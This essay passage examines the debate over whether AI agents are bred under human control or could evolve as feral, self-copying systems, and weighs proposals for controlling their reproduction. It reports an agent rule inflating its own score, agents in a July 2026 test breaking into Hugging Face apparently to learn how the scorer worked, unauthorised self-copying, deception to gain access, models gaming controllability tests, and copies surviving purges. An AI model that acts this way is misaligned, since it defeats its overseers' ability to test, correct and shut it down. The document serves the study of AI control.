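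By the definitions in *Evolvable AI*, the Darwin Gödel Machine is an example of breeding, because its researchers still decide what counts as success and can stop the copying. The system produces its own variation, but dog breeders never controlled mutation either.

The researchers control the standard less securely than a dog breeder does, though, because they select for skill with software, and software also runs the tests and the archive. In Eurisko, a rule raised its own score by getting credited for other rules' work. A coding agent that could change its recorded score would have descendants without becoming a better programmer. The system would then be somewhat more like an ecosystem, even though the researchers still believed they were choosing the parents.

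An incident in July 2026 shows that capable agents may target how they are scored. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the main purpose of the attack seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Breaking out of a test is not evolution, so a reader who commented on Boudry's essay went too far in taking the incident as evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral had collapsed. It would become evolution if agents left altered copies of themselves outside the test and some kinds of copy lasted longer than others.

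### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

Müller and colleagues think domestic breeding is a misleading guide to whether people can control AI. Thousands of years of breeding have made domestic animals easier to control, but farmers selected for traits such as the taste of milk or the size of a corn stalk, which do not help an animal or plant escape. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability. People control other species largely because people are more intelligent, so selecting AI systems for intelligence could remove the advantage that makes control possible.

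Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess computers for better play for decades, and that these computers now easily beat the best human players but are no harder to control. In his view, a wish to dominate or survive has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The example shows that greater ability does not always make a machine harder to control. But chess is a narrow skill, and nothing a chess program learns would help it copy itself to another computer. Developers want coding agents that can find faults in software and work for long periods without supervision, and these skills would help an agent do so. Boudry is right that an agent able to escape is not automatically inclined to, but a breeder also needs to know whether the ability and the inclination tend to occur together.

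The Price equation makes this more precise. Suppose that developers choose which systems to copy by adding up a task score *s* and a score *m* on tests of controllability, with weights b and d:

W = k + bs + dm

Here k is a constant that makes average fitness equal to 1. If copies resemble their parents exactly, the change in true controllability *c* is:

Δc̄ = b Cov(s, c) + d Cov(m, c)

The first term is the side effect of selecting for ability. It is zero if ability and controllability are unrelated, as Boudry's chess example suggests, and negative if more capable systems tend to be harder to control, as Müller and colleagues expect. The second term is positive if systems that pass the tests are more controllable than those that fail.

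Suppose b = 1 and Cov(s, c) = −0.3. If the tests are good and Cov(m, c) is 0.9, controllability rises whenever d is more than one third, so developers can select strongly for ability and still keep control. But if systems learn to pass the tests without being controllable, and Cov(m, c) falls to 0.1, d has to be more than 3, which means developers must give the tests more than three times as much weight as performance. If Cov(m, c) falls to zero, no weight on the tests is large enough to raise controllability.

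This shifts much of the dispute from intelligence to testing. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment, since successive models have scored better on alignment tests. Those scores are evidence that *m* has risen, but they support Boudry's position only to the extent that the tests still reflect how the models behave elsewhere.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that this will become harder to establish. As systems grow more complex, developers will have to judge them by their behaviour alone, without understanding how they work inside, and such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Over a billion uses, the system will fail about 10,000 times.

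Boudry accepts that developers may have to rely on behaviour, but notes that breeders did so for millennia, choosing dogs by temperament without knowing any genetics. This precedent is reassuring about common faults, which breeders see often enough to notice, but less so about rare ones. A breeder who misjudged a dog had one dangerous dog and its puppies, whereas a company can run millions of copies of a model before anyone notices the fault. A model might also work out that it is being tested, which a dog cannot do.

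### If some agents escaped

Nobody in the exchange defends letting AIs evolve freely. Boudry thinks it plausible that some will eventually go feral, by accident or through deliberate release. He and his critics disagree about how close this is and how bad it would be.

Müller and colleagues say in their reply that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They describe this copying as a possible route to the ecosystem scenario but acknowledge that it did not result from evolution. They were more cautious in their April paper, where they said that known agents could not fully self-replicate, according to The Brighter Side of News. Copying alone does not meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

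They also propose deception as a route. An AI that can mislead people may use that leverage to get the resources or access it needs to copy itself. If someone grants it access because of a false statement, it makes little difference whether the AI was deceiving for its own benefit or, as Boudry believes, merely imitating deceptive writing. But imitation would probably be less consistent than a strategy that selection had refined, so Boudry's distinction does affect how successful such an AI would be.

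If agents were copying themselves in the wild, attempts to remove them could make the survivors harder to remove. Suppose there are 10,000 copies, ten of which have an inherited ability to avoid detection. A purge that removes 99% of the ordinary copies and none of the resistant ones leaves about 100 ordinary copies and ten resistant ones. This raises the resistant share from 0.1% to 9%, and a second such purge raises it to 91%. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way, and Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that feral AIs might become resistant to removal.

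He nevertheless expects a long arms race without a final winner. Computer viruses have competed with antivirus software for decades, and some even alter their own code, but none has caused a true catastrophe. Similarly, parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Obedient AIs could also help hunt down feral ones.

Some of these precedents are weaker than others. Cyanobacteria took over most of the planet from their competitors, and a self-copying AI could similarly harm people by using resources they need. Boudry mentions that human hunters drove several large animals to extinction, but replies that those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated ones.

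Another commenter makes a point in Boudry's favour by distinguishing feral animals from wild ones. Feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets, but they still have the bodies and many of the habits that people bred into their ancestors, and they remain less hostile to people than wolves. An escaped AI would start with whatever dispositions its developers had given it, just as a xenobot's cells start with those that frog evolution gave them. It is uncertain how long the AI's dispositions would last. Selection in the wild takes many generations to change dogs, but software can produce new generations much faster.

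### Who should control the copying

Müller and colleagues propose preventing the ecosystem scenario by interrupting the cycle of copying, inheritance and selection. Their central demand, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is that AI reproduction remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". They would require a person's approval before a system deploys or hosts itself, and would review the origins of retrained and combined models. They also recommend routine tests that penalise deception, along with licences, audits and staged releases.

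Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides agree on the most important restriction, but he objects to the general principle behind the other restrictions. Müller and colleagues argue that because some experts think society could collapse, governments should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that people who reason this way count the dangers of a technology but not the harm of going without it, and he cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified rice. He accepts that a special rule may be justified when the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible.

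Complete control would be difficult for models whose weights people have already downloaded, and by the biologists' argument, incomplete control would favour systems that evade it. Partial control can still be useful, because fewer unsupervised copies mean fewer chances for a resistant variant to arise. A body's controls on its cells are also imperfect, but they prevent most cancers for most of an animal's life.

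The proposal also closely resembles an animal's separate germ line. An owner can apply the same principle to an agent system without waiting for regulation. Agents could learn and revise their notes during a task, but only a separate process they cannot alter would decide what later agents inherit. This gives the owner the final decision about what to copy, though the owner may still judge by a poor standard.

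Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators could not apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems without something to measure. They suggest checking each system for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances on its own.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something introduces variation, such as retraining or self-modification.
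- Rewards, benchmarks, sales or survival favour some versions over others.
- It can act on its surroundings, for example through a browser or rented computers.

They would also require developers to keep records of each version's ancestry and to sign every variant so that they can revoke it. Agents would not be allowed to acquire computing power or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers would have to show in advance that they could shut the agents down.

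Such checks would cover agent systems that change without retraining the underlying model. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, subagents, skills and memory during a single run. But both benchmark scores and survival count as sources of selection on the list, so the Darwin Gödel Machine would have at least three of the five properties even though researchers choose its tests. To tell whether agents are bred or evolve on their own, an inspector would also have to ask who can change the standard of success and whether anyone can still stop the copying.
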